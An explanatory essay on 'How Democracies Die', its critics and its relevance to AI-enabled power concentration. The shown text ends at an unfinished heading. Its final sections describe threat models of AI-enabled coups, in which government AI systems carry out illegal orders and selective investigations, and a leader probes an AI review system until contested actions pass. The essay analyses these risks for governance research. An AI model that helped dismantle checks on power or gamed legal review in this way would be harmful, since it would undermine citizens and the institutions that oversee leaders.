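# Levitsky and Ziblatt's "How Democracies Die" and AI-enabled power concentration

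## What does "How Democracies Die" argue?

*How Democracies Die* (2018), by the Harvard political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, is about how democracies turn into autocracies. Its central claim is that elected leaders have replaced soldiers as the main cause of democratic breakdown. Levitsky and Ziblatt had spent years studying breakdowns elsewhere, especially in Europe in the 1930s and Latin America in the 1970s, and turned to the United States when politicians there began to do things the two recognized from those cases. They define a democracy as a system with regular, free and fair elections, in which all adult citizens can vote and have basic civil liberties such as freedom of speech.

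Levitsky and Ziblatt compare countries where democracy broke down with countries where it survived a similar strain, look at what the politicians did differently, and apply the pattern to the United States. Their evidence is mostly case histories, with a few survey figures and counts, so the strength of their general claims depends on how well the cases were chosen.

According to the introduction of "How Democracies Die," coups accounted for nearly three in four democratic breakdowns during the Cold War. In Chile, the model case, jets bombed the presidential palace in September 1973, and within hours the president was dead and the armed forces were taking over. Since the Cold War ended, elected governments have caused most breakdowns, and Levitsky and Ziblatt's examples include Hungary, Peru, Russia, Turkey and Venezuela. This kind of breakdown is usually slow. Hugo Chávez won the Venezuelan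 presidency in 1998 and took what Levitsky and Ziblatt regard as his first clear steps toward authoritarianism in 2003, but observers widely recognized the country as an autocracy only in 2017, under his successor. As late as 2011, 51 percent of Venezuelans in a regional survey rated their country at 8 or more on a ten-point scale of democracy. The public has no obvious moment to react to, because the constitution stays in place, people still vote, and a legislature or a court has often approved the measures that weaken democracy.

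Political scientists call this democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of the institutions that sustain a democracy, led by those in office. The book is most concerned with backsliding in which an elected executive weakens the checks on its own power one by one. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo named this executive aggrandizement in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). She saw it increasing since the Cold War, while executive coups, in which a sitting leader removes the remaining checks and governs without them, were declining.

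### Keeping authoritarians out of office

Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that a democracy has two chances to stop such a leader, before the election and after it. The first depends on parties and other insiders, rather than voters, to keep would-be authoritarians away from power, a task called gatekeeping. In chapter 1, they point out that neither Hitler's party nor Mussolini's came close to a majority in a free election before taking power. In 1998, the year Chávez won, 60 percent of Venezuelans agreed that democracy is always the best form of government, compared with 53 percent of Chileans, whose democracy has lasted. Hitler, Mussolini and Chávez all had help from established politicians who expected to control them or did not take them seriously.

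Gatekeepers first have to recognize the danger. Building on the work of the political scientist Juan Linz, the authors propose four warning signs in a politician's words and conduct:

1. The politician rejects the democratic rules of the game, for example by refusing to accept credible election results.
2. The politician denies that opponents are legitimate, for example by baselessly describing them as criminals or foreign agents.
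3. The politician tolerates or encourages violence, which includes refusing to condemn violence by supporters.
4. The politician shows a readiness to curtail the civil liberties of opponents, including the media.

Even one sign is reason for concern. Populist outsiders, who claim to speak for the people against a corrupt elite, tend to show these signs. Between 1990 and 2012, voters in Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela chose fifteen presidents. Five of them were outsiders of this kind, and all five weakened democratic institutions. Levitsky and Ziblatt concede that the test misses some people. Viktor Orbán, for example, governed Hungary democratically from 1998 to 2002, and his turn to autocracy after he returned to power in 2010 was a surprise.

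"How Democracies Die" counts Belgium in the 1930s among the countries where mainstream parties kept authoritarians out of power. In the 1936 election two far-right authoritarian parties, Rex and a group of Flemish nationalists, won almost 20 percent of the vote. Rex's leader, Léon Degrelle, had come from the right edge of the Catholic Party, and some Catholics wanted an alliance with him against the Socialists. The Catholic Party's leaders barred members from cooperating with Rex, screened candidates for Rexist sympathies and expelled those who voiced extremist views. The Socialists, now the largest party in parliament, could not form a government alone. King Leopold III persuaded the main parties to share power under the Catholic prime minister, Paul van Zeeland, whom the Socialists distrusted but accepted. When Degrelle stood against van Zeeland in a by-election in 1937, Catholics, Liberals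 and Socialists united behind the prime minister, and Degrelle lost.

The opposite happened in Venezuela. In February 1992 Chávez, then a junior officer, led a failed coup. That same night Rafael Caldera, a former president whose career was fading, spoke sympathetically in congress about the rebels' cause. The speech revived his career. He left the party he had founded, won the presidency as an independent in 1993, and dropped all charges against Chávez the following year. The release was popular, and Caldera had promised it in his campaign. But he could have let the trial finish and pardoned Chávez afterward. Dropping the charges instead turned a failed coup leader into a plausible candidate. Like most of the Venezuelan elite, Caldera thought Chávez was a passing fad.

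Levitsky and Ziblatt argue in chapter 2 that American parties were once very good at keeping extremists out. State and local party committees picked the delegates who chose the presidential candidate, and party bosses avoided extremists because they wanted safe candidates who could win. In 1923 the magazine *Collier's* polled its readers about the presidency, and the carmaker Henry Ford, whose newspaper published antisemitic conspiracy theories, beat all twelve others. The magazine then asked 116 party leaders, who ranked him a distant fifth, and his candidacy went nowhere. The same system shut out most ordinary party members, especially women, minorities and the poor. Levitsky and Ziblatt see no way around this trade-off, because strong gatekeepers may ignore the people, while weak ones may let through a popular demagogue.

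The system ended after 1968, when Hubert Humphrey won the Democratic nomination without entering a single primary, while police fought antiwar protesters outside the convention. The party set up the McGovern–Fraser Commission to rethink the process, and from 1972 both parties used binding primaries, in which voters in each state elected most of the delegates, whom the candidates had selected in advance for their loyalty. Party leaders could no longer strike a deal at the convention. The Democrats later restored some of this power by reserving 15 to 20 percent of delegate places for elected officials, but the Republicans did not.

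Binding primaries do not fully explain what followed, because outsiders kept losing for decades after 1972. Candidates still needed the support of donors, newspaper editors and local politicians in every state, so party insiders kept an informal veto. "How Democracies Die" argues in chapter 3 that the growth of outside money and the rise of cable news and social media later weakened that veto. The number of outsiders who publicly sought either party's nomination rose from one between 1945 and 1968 to eighteen between 1996 and 2016. When Donald Trump won the 2016 South Carolina primary, no sitting Republican governor, senator or member of the House had endorsed him.

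### Three steps in office

Once in office, an elected authoritarian faces courts, a legislature, a press and an opposition. In Chapter 4, "How Democracies Die" compares how such a leader weakens these checks to a soccer match in which one side captures the referees, sidelines the other side's best players and rewrites the rules.

The referees are the courts and the agencies that can investigate and punish, such as prosecutors, police and tax authorities. A leader who captures the courts is protected from the law and can use it against everyone else. In Venezuela, the constituent assembly elected in 1999 gave itself the power to dissolve other state institutions, contrary to an earlier supreme court ruling. The court, fearing for its survival, ruled this constitutional. Its president resigned, saying the court had "committed suicide to avoid being assassinated", and two months later a new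 tribunal replaced it. In 2004 the government enlarged that tribunal from twenty seats to thirty-two and filled the new seats with loyalists. Over the next nine years, the tribunal never ruled against the government.

Russia shows that second use. In July 2000, less than three months into his presidency, Vladimir Putin told twenty-one of the country's richest businessmen that they were free to make money so long as they stayed out of politics. After Boris Berezovsky's television station became critical, the state soon revived a fraud case against him, and he fled abroad. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the richest man in Russia, went on financing opposition parties. The state arrested him in 2003 for tax evasion, embezzlement and fraud, and he spent nearly a decade in prison. These few prosecutions kept nearly all the others out of politics, and the opposition parties ran short of money. Leaders also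 buy opponents off. In Peru, the intelligence adviser Vladimiro Montesinos paid television owners millions of dollars and planned the evening news with them.

New rules then make the advantage last. Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in the Hungarian parliament in 2010 and used that majority to rewrite the constitution and electoral laws. It adopted voting rules that favored the largest party, redrew districts to its benefit and banned campaign advertising in private media. In the 2014 election, its share of the vote fell from 53 percent to 44.5 percent, but it kept its two-thirds majority.

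Leaders need not plan any of this. Alberto Fujimori entered Peru's 1990 presidential race to publicize his run for the senate, and won. His opponents controlled congress and had appointed the supreme court. He insulted them and governed by decree, and they curbed his powers and came within a few votes of removing him. On April 5, 1992, after less than two years of escalation, he dissolved congress and the constitution, which was an executive coup in Bermeo's sense.

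Peru was also suffering hyperinflation and a guerrilla war, and Fujimori's approval rose to 81 percent after the coup. Crises speed up all three steps because they remove the usual obstacles. The public rallies to the leader. George W. Bush's approval went from 53 to 90 percent after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and few politicians will oppose a president with that much support. People also accept measures they would otherwise resist. In 1997, 29 percent of Americans thought that fighting terrorism required giving up some civil liberties; after September 11, 55 percent did. Most constitutions also give the executive extra powers in an emergency, so much of the power grab can be legal. Some leaders manufacture the emergency. Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in the Philippines in 1972 after bombings that American intelligence officials believed his own government's forces had carried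 out.

### The two norms

Written constitutions do not reliably prevent any of this. Argentina copied two-thirds of its 1853 constitution from the American text and still had rigged elections and military coups. Every constitution has gaps and ambiguous phrases, and a politician can obey its words while defeating its purpose. In chapter 5, Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that stable democracies also depend on informal norms, unwritten rules upheld by people's expectations and reactions rather than by courts. Such norms require more than good character in the person in office, because others must notice violations and punish them with criticism, ridicule or ostracism.

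Levitsky and Ziblatt consider two norms most important. Mutual toleration means that political rivals accept each other as legitimate contenders for power. They may think the other side's ideas foolish and weep when it wins, but they do not treat its victory as the end of the country. Institutional forbearance means not using a legal power to its full extent when doing so would violate the spirit of the system. For example, American presidents left office after two terms for nearly 150 years before any law required it. The opposite of forbearance is constitutional hardball, legal scholar Mark Tushnet's term for using legal powers to the limit for lasting partisan advantage. Argentina's constitution was vague about presidents' authority to issue decrees. Its elected presidents issued twenty-five between 1853 and 1989, and Carlos Menem then issued 336 in less than one term.

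Each norm supports the other, and they fail together. If politicians believe that their rivals will destroy the country, losing an election becomes intolerable, and they have a reason to use every legal power they have against those rivals. The rivals then conclude that they were right to be afraid. The book's fullest example is Chile before the 1973 coup. Salvador Allende, a socialist, came first in the 1970 presidential election with 36 percent of the vote, which left the choice to congress. By custom congress elected the leading candidate, but the right tried to install the runner-up. Allende won and, lacking a majority in congress, used legal loopholes to get around it. The opposition replied with votes of censure against ministers, previously reserved for exceptional cases, and when the senate removed his interior minister, Allende made him defense minister. By August 1973 the lower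 house had declared the government unconstitutional, and less than a month later the army took power. Outside forces also contributed (the book mentions that the CIA funded the right-wing National Party), so the loss of norms is at most part of the explanation.

In chapter 6, Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 attempt to enlarge the Supreme Court is the case where a norm held. The Court had struck down large parts of the New Deal, his program against the Depression. He had just won reelection with 61 percent of the vote, and his party had solid majorities in both houses of Congress. Roosevelt proposed to add one justice for every sitting justice over seventy, up to a total of fifteen, which would have given him six appointments at once. This was legal, since the Constitution does not fix the number of justices. Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that when one party controls both the presidency and the legislature,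 the usual danger is that the legislature stops checking the president.

Instead, Roosevelt's own party stopped him. Senior members of the House Judiciary Committee kept the bill in committee, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, and the Senate rejected it 70 to 20. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report, which seven Democrats signed according to HistoryNet, objected that the bill "applies force to the judiciary". One Democratic opponent, Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming, had sat next to Eleanor Roosevelt at a White House dinner two weeks before the plan came out.

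The norm was probably not the only reason Democrats rejected Roosevelt's plan. In the spring of 1937 the Court began to uphold New Deal laws, and in May one of its conservatives announced his retirement, which gave Roosevelt a seat to fill without the plan. Democrats could now reject it without losing the New Deal. Many had objected from the first days, when opposing him still looked risky, so the Court's change of course cannot explain all of the resistance. But it probably made the final vote easier, and we cannot tell from this case whether the party would still have rejected the plan if the New Deal had depended on it.

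Levitsky and Ziblatt acknowledge that these norms rested on racial exclusion. After the Civil War, Republicans and Democrats came to tolerate each other only once they had taken racial equality off the agenda. The Compromise of 1877 withdrew federal troops from the South, and a bill to protect Black voters through federal oversight of elections failed in 1890. Southern states then used poll taxes and literacy tests to push Black turnout from 61 percent in 1880 to 2 percent in 1912, and the Democrats ruled the region alone for generations. White politicians of both parties had much in common and little to fear from each other. Some of the Democrats who resisted Roosevelt in the name of constitutional government, such as Edward Cox of Georgia, represented states that denied most of their Black citizens the vote. The book argues that the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 finally made the country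 fully democratic, but that the same process of inclusion polarized it and strained both norms.

Writers on AI governance use "AI-enabled power concentration" to mean a small group gaining control over major decisions because it commands AI that does work once done by many people. For instance, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a few people using a huge AI workforce to seize power over existing institutions or make them obsolete. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the most direct version, in which military and government leaders replace their personnel with AI systems loyal only to them and no longer need human supporters for a coup.

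## How well has the book's argument held up?

Most reviewers admired *How Democracies Die*. In *A Whimper, Not a Bang*, Rozenshtein (2018) called it "a terrific entry" in the debate over American democracy. The journal *Perspectives on Politics* ran a symposium on the book the same year, with Sheri Berman and Valerie Bunce among the contributors. The more serious objections are about how much two unwritten norms can explain.

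### What the critics objected to

In *Democracy and Its Discontents* (2019), the historian Adam Tooze called Levitsky and Ziblatt "strikingly naive when it comes to power". He argued that Chilean democracy ended in 1973 in a violent clash over social and economic reform, in which American security agencies took a side, and that extreme partisanship was only part of it. Similarly, he argued that the rebuilding of German conservatism after 1945, which Levitsky and Ziblatt hold up as an example for the Republican Party, was possible only because of total military defeat.

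A defender of the book can answer that norms explain an earlier stage, when politicians escalate until soldiers have a chance to intervene. That is reasonable, although in Chile the escalation and the conflict over property grew together, and a single case history cannot separate them. Levitsky and Ziblatt have since moved some way toward Tooze, with an argument about force and money. *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (2026), their *Foreign Affairs* article with the political scientist Lucan Way, describes the federal immigration agency as a poorly regulated paramilitary force. It lists among the opposition's strengths hundreds of billionaires, dozens of law firms that earn at least $1 billion a year and more than 1,700 private universities and colleges.

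David Runciman, reviewing the book in *The Guardian* in 2018, thought it relied too much on history and underrated newer dangers such as social media. Jan-Werner Müller, writing in *The Nation* ("Democracy's Midlife Crisis"), considered it the most coherent book of its kind but distrusted analogies with countries that had never been proper liberal democracies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that participants in the American debate, especially pessimists, often cite other countries as evidence.

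The best reply to Runciman is a forecast that came largely true. In *The Path to American Authoritarianism* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Levitsky and Way used foreign cases to predict that Trump would turn state agencies against his rivals. A year later, Levitsky and colleagues could point to actual or threatened investigations of dozens of his critics. But they admit that they did not foresee how routinely the administration would break the law, for example by freezing money that Congress had appropriated. This is awkward for the book because forbearance concerns powers that a leader legally has, and withholding appropriated money breaks a written rule.

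Jason Willick, in *The Wall Street Journal*, accused Levitsky and Ziblatt of violating their own norm of mutual toleration. He thought they demonized Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz and so unintentionally showed how democratic politics unravels. The conservative *Claremont Review of Books* likewise complained that they, like other writers on the subject, find authoritarian traits almost entirely on the right. But mutual toleration does not require silence about what a rival has done, because the norm would be useless if nobody could invoke it against a violator.

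That answer works only if observers judge both parties by the same standard, and there is some reason to doubt that political scientists do. In July 2026, Bright Line Watch, which regularly surveys political scientists about American democracy, asked them about several hardball tactics. According to the group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), they considered most of the tactics inappropriate but strongly supported statehood for Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, and an initiative to elect the president by national popular vote. Democratic voters had also liked those tactics best in 2019. The distinction is defensible, since both changes would make votes count more equally, but a Republican could fairly suspect that it is partisan.

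A reviewer in *Times Higher Education* had a different worry, that the book's defense of party leaders choosing candidates behind closed doors treats democracy as constitutional checks and balances rather than rule by the people. In their next book, Levitsky and Ziblatt firmly supported majority rule.

### From unwritten norms to written rules

*Tyranny of the Minority* (2023) puts much of the blame on the Constitution. The Electoral College and the Senate, where every state has two seats regardless of population, can let a party govern without winning most of the votes. Between 1992 and 2020, Republicans won the popular vote for president once and the presidency three times. Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that this protected the party from the usual electoral penalty for extremism. They propose formal reforms, including abolishing the Electoral College, ending the filibuster (the Senate rule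 that lets a minority block most bills), setting term limits for Supreme Court justices and making the Constitution easier to amend.

The two books are compatible, but the second weakens the claim that norms matter more than written rules, because it presents bad rules as part of the reason the norms failed. The 2024 election complicated the second book's argument because Trump won the popular vote, so abolishing the Electoral College would not by itself have kept him out. Levitsky and Ziblatt could plausibly answer that a party forced to seek majorities since 2000 would have become more moderate long before 2024, but nobody can check this.

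### Voters, polarization and the odds of breakdown

Someone has to punish politicians who break norms, and voters are an obvious choice. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested whether they do in *Democracy in America?* (2020). They showed a national sample of Americans pairs of invented candidates whose party, policies and background varied at random. Some candidates took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party. Because the researchers assigned these positions at random, they could measure how much support a candidate lost by taking one.

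In Graham and Svolik's survey experiment, candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7 percent of the vote overall, but only about 3.5 percent in pairings that resembled real elections, where party and policy usually go together. Only about 13 percent of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position when that meant voting for the other party. Graham and Svolik also studied a 2017 special election in Montana, where the Republican candidate assaulted a reporter on the eve of the election, after many people had already voted by mail. They compared the mail ballots with those cast on election day and again found a limited response.

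Although a loss of 3.5 percent can still decide a close race, the experiment mostly supports Levitsky and Ziblatt, who rely on party leaders rather than voters to stop authoritarians. It also supports their worry about polarization, because respondents with stronger party loyalties were less willing to punish their own side.

Little cross-country evidence links polarization to democratic backsliding. In *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches*, Iakovlev (2026) finds only one study that demonstrates a robust link. That study, Orhan (2022), covers about a hundred country-years (one country observed for one year) and relies on surveys of ordinary citizens. But mutual toleration is a norm among politicians, and researchers have rarely measured hostility among politicians across countries. Iakovlev has begun to do so by using language models to score how members of parliament in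 Britain, Hungary and Italy talk about opposing parties, but three countries are too few to show whether such hostility leads to backsliding.

Even a solid correlation would not establish the cause. Mason (2026), in *Polarization Is Not the Problem*, argues that Americans' anger at one another is a response to a movement that wants to reverse sixty years of social progress. If she is right, asking both sides to be more tolerant addresses the anger but not its cause.

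*How Democracies Die* naturally focuses on democracies that died, but Kurt Weyland, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, also counted those that survived. In *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat* (2024), he examined forty populist governments in Latin America and Europe and found that seven had destroyed democracy. The leaders of those seven faced weak institutions and also had an unusual opportunity, such as a severe crisis they could resolve or a windfall from oil or gas.

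Weyland's result is the most direct challenge to the book's ranking of norms above rules, because in his account formal institutions provide most of the protection. But the result doesn't cleanly separate rules from norms, since an institution is strong when officials follow its rules, and whether they do depends partly on norms.

Whether democracy has declined worldwide depends on how it is measured. Brownlee and Miao, in *Why Democracies Survive*, cite Freedom House figures of 116 electoral democracies at the start of the 2010s and 115 at the end. Those totals don't show how many countries joined or left the list, or any loss of freedom too small to remove a country from it. V-Dem, a Swedish institute, rates countries in much finer detail. Its 2026 report finds that democracy for the average person in the world is back to its 1978 level, according to the Shanker Institute's *Is America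 Still a Democracy?* Both can be right, since declines in a few large countries can lower the average person's score without changing the number of democracies much.

### Is the United States still a democracy?

Levitsky and colleagues say that the United States ceased to be a full democracy in 2025. They call the new system competitive authoritarianism, in which parties compete in real elections but those in power routinely abuse the state to punish critics and tilt the contest. They say the administration replaced professionals at the Justice Department and the FBI with loyalists, who then targeted the president's opponents. The legal bills and fear can discourage opposition even when a case doesn't end in prison. Citing *The Washington Post*, they report that top law firms represented the plaintiffs in roughly 75 percent of the lawsuits against Trump's executive orders in his first term,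 but only 15 percent of those in 2025.

They also think the damage is reversible. The courts are more independent than in any other competitive authoritarian regime, the armed forces remain professional, and the opposition is united in one party. Trump's approval was in the low 40s when they wrote, while Chávez, Fujimori and Putin were all above 80 percent when they imposed authoritarian rule. Levitsky and Way (2026), in *Competitive Authoritarianism in America*, later scored the country on eleven criteria from their earlier study of 35 regimes and found it comparable to Orbán's Hungary and far milder than Russia or Serbia in the 1990s.

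Weyland disagrees. In Michigan Public's *Concerns over autocracy in the U.S. continue to grow* (2026), he says Trump was a "steamroller" in the first months of his second term but then began to meet resistance. For example, the comedian Jimmy Kimmel went off the air after the administration threatened his network's owner, but he soon returned and kept mocking the president. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, says in the same report that the United States is already an "electoral autocracy".

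The political scientist Frances Lee made her disagreement testable by predicting in September 2026 that the midterm elections would follow the normal pattern, in which the president's party loses seats and the losers accept the results. In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026), she concludes that she was too cautious. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century. Trump said he accepted the results, and by November 9 the losing candidates had conceded, though some very close races were still undecided. In *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, McFaul (2026) interprets the same election as the defeat of a real autocratic project. He thinks Democratic victories in the House and Senate ensure that any further attempts will fail.

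None of this refutes Levitsky and Way, who wrote before the vote that oppositions do win unfair elections. Poland's opposition won in 2023, although the ruling party had packed the courts and filled the public media with loyalists. But if oppositions can win unfair elections, a government's defeat cannot count as evidence against their label. The remaining dispute is whether selective prosecution and pressure on the press are enough to disqualify a country as a democracy when its government can still lose badly.

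Political scientists are divided on this. In July 2026, the 568 who answered Bright Line Watch's survey rated American democracy at 60 out of 100 on average, up from a low of 53 in April 2025 but below the 67 they gave it just before Trump returned to office. They had recently rated Mexico at 60 and Canada at 88. Fifty-five percent said the country had free and fair elections with only moderate checks on power, and 41 percent said it had unfair elections with weak checks. Only 3 percent thought the checks were strong, so the disagreement is mainly about elections. The midterms, held after the survey, may have changed some minds.

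The fight over congressional districts is an example of the spiral the book describes. Texas Republicans redrew their state's map outside the usual ten-year cycle, California Democrats responded by redrawing theirs, and many other states followed or considered doing so. In states where Democrats had tried to redraw the map, 48 percent of Republicans trusted their state's vote count, compared with 73 percent where neither party had tried and 85 percent where Republicans had. Democrats showed the same pattern, but less strongly. These states also differ in other ways, so redistricting may not explain the whole gap.

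But public approval of such redistricting fell from 30 to 20 percent between September 2025 and July 2026, and from 52 to 34 percent among Republicans. The new maps also worked less well than intended. North Carolina's Republican legislators wanted to win eleven of the state's fourteen seats, but according to Sides and Lee, Democrats were on course to hold ten. After the election, Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, found that 81 percent of voters who had backed Republican candidates were confident that their own vote had been counted accurately.

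Lee attributes the Republican losses to the cost of living and the war with Iran, among other issues, and notes that the losses were almost exactly what past elections would lead us to expect for a president this unpopular. That fits Graham and Svolik's experiment, since voters can remove a government that abuses its power even if they don't care very much about the abuse.

### What survives

The best-supported part of the book is its description of how elected leaders weaken democracy. Scholars who disagree about whether the United States is still a democracy mostly agree on which acts are dangerous. The methods Levitsky and Ziblatt found in other countries also helped predict what happened in the United States.

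There is also good evidence that norms restrain presidents in ways written rules do not. Levitsky and colleagues point out that George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Joe Biden all kept the FBI directors they inherited, despite the directors' links to the other party. Each president could legally have fired the director. The Constitution's text was the same when Trump took office, so it cannot explain why he behaved differently.

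The claim that norms matter *more* than rules has less support. In 2026 the Supreme Court ended the legal protection that had kept presidents from firing the leaders of independent agencies, but it also ruled against Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board. Cook kept her seat because judges enforced a written rule, regardless of how far forbearance had eroded. It is also unclear how often the loss of norms leads to the loss of democracy. An essay in American Affairs objects that much of this literature assumes eroded norms automatically lead to an authoritarian regime, and Weyland's count suggests that they usually don't. The evidence fits a more modest claim, that rules and norms both depend on enough judges, officials and party leaders being willing to act on them even when doing so could hurt their own interests.

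## How could AI help an elected leader dismantle checks on power?

An elected leader who wants to weaken the checks on power needs many people to help or at least go along. People have to audit the opposition's donors, draft a new election law and defend it in court, and any of them can refuse, stall or call a reporter. Writers on AI governance worry that AI systems will take over much of this work and do it as told, though few of them cite "How Democracies Die" when they raise this concern.

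### Who uses the book

Forethought's report on coups has a section on backsliding that relies on other political scientists. The report's reference list includes Bermeo's article and *Backsliding* (2021) by Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, but nothing by Levitsky and Ziblatt. The 80,000 Hours profile says that democratic backsliding all the way to dictatorship happens but is rare, and it focuses mainly on power grabs that need no human helpers.

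*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) cites the book, along with Bermeo and one other scholar, for the general point that leaders now weaken democracy in small steps that don't look like a coup. For constitutional hardball, it cites Tushnet directly. Iakovlev, who is not writing about AI and power, cites the book for its two norms but merges them into "mutual forbearance."

Other works share the book's ideas but credit someone else. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) cite Bermeo when they warn that democracies may slide toward authoritarianism if their shared norms erode, which is close to the book's central argument. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) cites an earlier book by Ziblatt, on conservative parties, for a point about how easily capital can move abroad. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein reviewed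 "How Democracies Die" in 2018 and now writes about AI and the presidency, but his argument is about management and hardly touches on norms.

The gap exists because Levitsky and Ziblatt ask why politicians hold back, while most of the AI writers ask what happens when a leader stops needing other people's cooperation. The AI writers' question is closer to Tooze's complaint that the book neglects power. Von Knebel argues that elites extended the vote largely because they needed soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers, and that automation could end all three needs. Forethought compares this to oil-rich countries, whose governments can live off the revenue and have less reason to answer to citizens. The argument is plausible, but von Knebel concedes that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data. It also concerns the long run, and AI could affect the three steps in the book well before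 most people are out of work.

### Officials who can say no

The first step is to capture the courts and agencies that act as referees. The Venezuelan government could capture its supreme tribunal with a few dozen appointments. But a tax authority or police force has thousands of employees, and a leader can't easily replace them all with loyalists.

Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by legal scholars, explains why such employees sometimes resist. The law protects them from being fired for refusing an illegal order, a later president's prosecutors might charge them for obeying one, and they have their own moral and political commitments. None of these reasons applies to an AI system unless someone designs it that way. The scholars expect developers to optimize government systems for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

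They also expect fewer leaks. Employees who spoke up exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, whereas government AI systems will have to keep secrets, so officials may give them the most controversial jobs. Although people also committed those abuses, having people involved gives the public a chance of finding out, sometimes only years later.

Government AI systems won't necessarily obey a leader's every order. Forethought expects strong pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms as well as their leaders' instructions. In one of its scenarios, a popular president demands systems that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. The press objects and some officials resign, but he goes ahead and the courts let him. Officials in this scenario can refuse only when the system is being installed, because afterwards nobody is left to refuse individual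 orders. The decision to install such a system is therefore much more important than it looks at the time, especially in a body that is supposed to check the executive, such as an electoral commission.

### When restraint was only a shortage of staff

The second step is to sideline opponents, often by enforcing ordinary laws against them. Forethought observes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. This matters for the book's argument because outsiders can't tell whether officials leave a power unused out of forbearance or because they are too busy.

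In the United States, anyone who pays a nanny or housekeeper more than a modest sum in a year owes Social Security and Medicare taxes on the wages. Many households ignore this, and the government seldom checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million households break the rule and 100 investigators work on it. If each case takes 20 hours and each investigator works 1,800 hours a year, the investigators can examine 9,000 households a year, or less than 1 percent. If AI agents could go through a household's payments and tax returns for $5, examining all million households would cost $5 million.

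A president who wants to hurt the opposition could start by investigating its 5,000 largest donors. Human investigators would need more than half of their capacity for the year to do this, and they would soon notice whose names were on the files. With AI, the investigations would cost $25,000, and no investigator would need to see the list. Every donor billed as a result would owe the money.

The investigators in this example had left nannies' employers alone for lack of time, not because of a norm, so nobody has given up a principle. Criticism from peers also works badly against a leader who can truthfully claim to be enforcing the law.

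Written rules help somewhat. Federal law bars the president from requesting an audit of a particular taxpayer, so the donor list would be illegal, but an investigator is the person most likely to reveal it. Defendants can also claim selective prosecution, but they generally have to show that the government singled them out for an improper reason and spared similar people. The Lawfare scholars ask whether AI will require courts to rethink these doctrines.

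If the government pursued all million households, enforcement would be harsh but even-handed, and angry voters would probably get the law changed. Pursuing only a few thousand avoids that reaction. The danger comes from combining cheap enforcement with the freedom to choose targets, and it grows with the number of laws that most people break without thinking.

Peterson describes a similar case, in which an executive quietly uses a regulatory agency against political opponents. In a traditional agency, the executive has to persuade many officers to read the rules selectively and write consistent justifications. If the agency already uses a language model to review cases, the model can process many cases and produce plausible justifications for them. Officials can also revise a submission until it passes.

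AI doesn't make it noticeably easier to fire an FBI director, which takes a letter, or to carry out Roosevelt's court plan, which would have required six nominations. Where presidents held back from these steps, something other than a lack of staff stopped them. AI could help more with audits, inspections, investigations and surveillance, which require labor. Putin prosecuted a few rich men to frighten the rest, but a leader with AI investigators could open a file on every one of them. Contested cases would still have to go before human judges, who have limited time.

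Surveillance is already getting easier. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media about a Texas police officer who searched license plate cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. Without the camera network, many police departments would have had to cooperate to follow one person's car nationwide, and some would probably have asked why.

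### Loopholes and speed

In the third step, leaders rewrite the rules, and AI could do the work of a very large legal department. Forethought thinks a leader with exclusive access to highly capable AI could use it to find loopholes and remove checks in ways that are easy to deny. How much this helps depends on the leader's support in the legislature. Orbán hardly needed loopholes because he had a two-thirds majority, but Allende did, and so would a president facing a hostile or evenly divided Congress.

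Peterson formally models how loophole-hunting could work inside an agency. He divides an executive's possible actions into clearly allowed, clearly forbidden and contested, and a review procedure marks each one "pass" or "flag." To make AI usable in government, officials have to turn vague legal standards into stable criteria, which are easy to learn. The government that builds the system may have good intentions, but with some probability an autocrat inherits it. He can then submit one version of a contested action after another until he learns which versions pass.

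In the model, better records and more standardized rules at first make abuse easier to catch. But once blatant violations have been deterred, further reforms that increase both can raise the risk, because they mainly help an insider who wants to stay just within the limits. The model contains no data, so it can't be used to estimate how common this is. Peterson also accepts that any standardized procedure can be learned, with or without AI. He thinks AI adds to the problem because one kind of system can serve many agencies, which then all need such criteria.

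The opposition can look for loopholes too, and for ways to close them. If its lawyers have equally good AI, the leader loses much of the advantage, which is why Forethought stresses *exclusive* access so heavily. But even with equal tools, the executive still has an advantage. It has more places to use AI because it runs far more programs than Congress or the courts, and it can act on one person's decision, while Congress has to assemble a majority.

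AI can also let a leader act before anyone stops them. American courts often protect people with injunctions, orders that halt a government action before it does damage. Grant recipients have time to ask for one if an agency cancels a few grants a week, but if AI lets the agency review and cancel ten thousand overnight, they have to sue afterward. The Lawfare scholars point out that compensation from the federal government is hard to get and may come too late. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that checks and balances "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds." A court can still order the agency to restore the grants, so speed helps a leader most where the harm is hard to undo, as when a newspaper has closed or an election has passed.

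The Lawfare scholars add that it may be hard to prove the government was behind something an AI system did online, such as hacking a rival politician. They also say that fast-moving threats from AI may lead presidents to rely more on emergency powers. In the book's cases, emergency powers sped up the other steps in dismantling checks on power.

Forethought thinks this sort of backsliding could end in an executive coup, with a leader so dominant that he can dismiss the legislature without meaningful opposition. It treats seizing power with automated armed forces as a separate route. The difference matters because the first route doesn't require such forces.

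### Would a stronger president be more democratic?

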